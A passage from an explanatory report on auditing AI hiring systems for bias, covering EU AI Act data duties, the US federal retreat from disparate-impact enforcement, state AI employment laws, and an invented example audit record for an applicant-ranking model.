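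Workday says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, since most applicants for any popular job are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare rejection rates by age, for similar applicants and jobs, with the features on and off. That requires records of who was scored and how old they were, which employers and vendors could start keeping now.

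### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats many systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Article 10 sets rules for the data that providers (the companies that develop these systems) use to train and test them.

Several of these rules match the checks in an audit. A provider must examine the origin and original purpose of its data, how the data were labelled, and what it assumes they measure. It must look for and take steps to correct gaps in the data and biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, particularly where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

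The Act doesn't specify a test or a maximum gap between groups. Ceccon and colleagues warn that this leaves providers unsure how much work on bias is enough. The flexibility helps because a fixed ratio would suit some decisions badly, but it may also make a weak audit hard to distinguish from a lawful one.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which can make bias impossible to measure. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access and reuse, not pass the data to others, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in this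 sensitive category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

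These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply in December 2026. An organisation should check the latest official text for its own date and for changes to other provisions, including the permission to use sensitive data.

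European equality law already prohibits *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to prove intent.

### The federal retreat in the United States

American law has a similar idea called *disparate-impact liability*. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

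Congress wrote the idea into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

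In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) explains. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law that covers organisations receiving federal money.

On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest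 record guidance* that the agency has also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

The federal government is also cutting back the demographic data it collects. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' race and sex by type of job. In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end these reports (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*, 2026). It had argued that the burden outweighed the benefit and that the requirement might promote discrimination (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026).

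Title VII still applies. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cites lawyers and economists who point out that the Justice Department's June opinion does not bind courts or protect employers from private lawsuits and state enforcement. Some advise clients to keep monitoring, partly because a later administration could reverse the policy. But labour economists reported fewer new clients asking for broad audits in recent years.

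### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Almost any job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its results until the numbers match across groups.

New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

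The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

Supporters reply that intent is the wrong test when a practice keeps out people who could do the job. Duke Power's diploma requirement did the same harm whatever its managers intended. Intent is also hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision, because a model has no intent. Civil rights advocates fear that the opinion will make it harder for Black workers and other marginalised groups to prove discrimination, according to *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026).

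Supporters also argue that the law does not require quotas, because an employer can justify a gap by showing that the practice is related to the job. *Ricci* also limits an employer's freedom to discard test results because of race. But according to the opinion, New Haven felt pressure to do so anyway.

The pressure is a real problem, particularly if managers treat the four-fifths rule as a target, but the opinion's remedy also weakens a useful check. Under the opinion, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and the EEOC's current rules on validation studies are unlawful. Those studies test whether a selection method predicts job performance. Without them, an employer could use a model with a poor label and defend it with only a plausible explanation.

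The dispute also complicates audits. The opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination for replacing a model because of a racial gap, and a different claim for keeping it. It should take legal advice before choosing between models because of such a gap. Replacing a label because it measures job performance badly is easier to defend on either view, since the reason is accuracy.

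### State laws that remain

California applies its employment discrimination law to automated systems, including their unintended effects. Regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and often to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

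Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required regular impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After postponing it, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review. These rights may expose individual mistakes, but a rejected person cannot tell from a single explanation whether outcomes differ between groups.

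Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. Mills reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer with applicants in several states should check each state's rules, because an audit that meets New York City's requirements may not cover age or disability, or include the records that California expects.

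### A one-page audit record

A short record lets a manager, regulator or later auditor see what the organisation checked and who acted on the findings. Each row should point to the full analysis, and the record should include tests the organisation could not carry out. This invented example covers a model that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs and recommended 450 of 1,200.

**System:** applicant ranking, version 3. **Owner:** head of recruitment. **Auditor:** outside statistician, reporting to the board.

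| Check | Evidence | Result | Who decided what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system predicts | Scores compared with blind reviews of 300 employees' calls | The label is "stayed 12 months". At equal scores, women handled calls better than men | Operations director: retrain on call quality |
| What was left out | Interviews with managers, staff and applicants | Nothing measures skill with distressed callers | Head of recruitment: assess it at interview |
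| Training data | Count of missing outcomes | 6,900 of 9,000 past applicants were never hired, so have no label | Head of recruitment: interview 50 random low scorers each quarter |
| Categories | 200 career gaps sorted by cause | One category combines illness, childcare and unemployment | Operations director: remove it |
| Objective | Four models compared on the same records | Two are equally accurate, and one has a smaller age gap | Board: take legal advice, then decide by 1 May |
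| Results by sex | Selection rates | Women 35%, men 40%. Ratio 0.88, z = 1.8 | Owner: test again after six months |
| Results by age | Selection rates | 40 and over 25%, under 40 41%. Ratio 0.62, z = 4.5 | Chief executive: stop rejecting people by score until retraining |
| Reliability of outcomes | Two assessors regraded 200 files without seeing scores | They judged 22 of 100 low scorers suitable | Operations director: lower the threshold |
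| Language model that summarises résumés | 500 paired applications with different names | No clear gap, but the test could miss gaps under 2 points | Owner: repeat when the prompt or model changes |
| System in use | Log of overrides | Recruiters overrode 3 of 750 low scores | Head of recruitment: have a second person review 50 rejections a month |
| Results by disability | Voluntary survey | Not tested, because only 8% answered | Owner: reword the question and explain its purpose |
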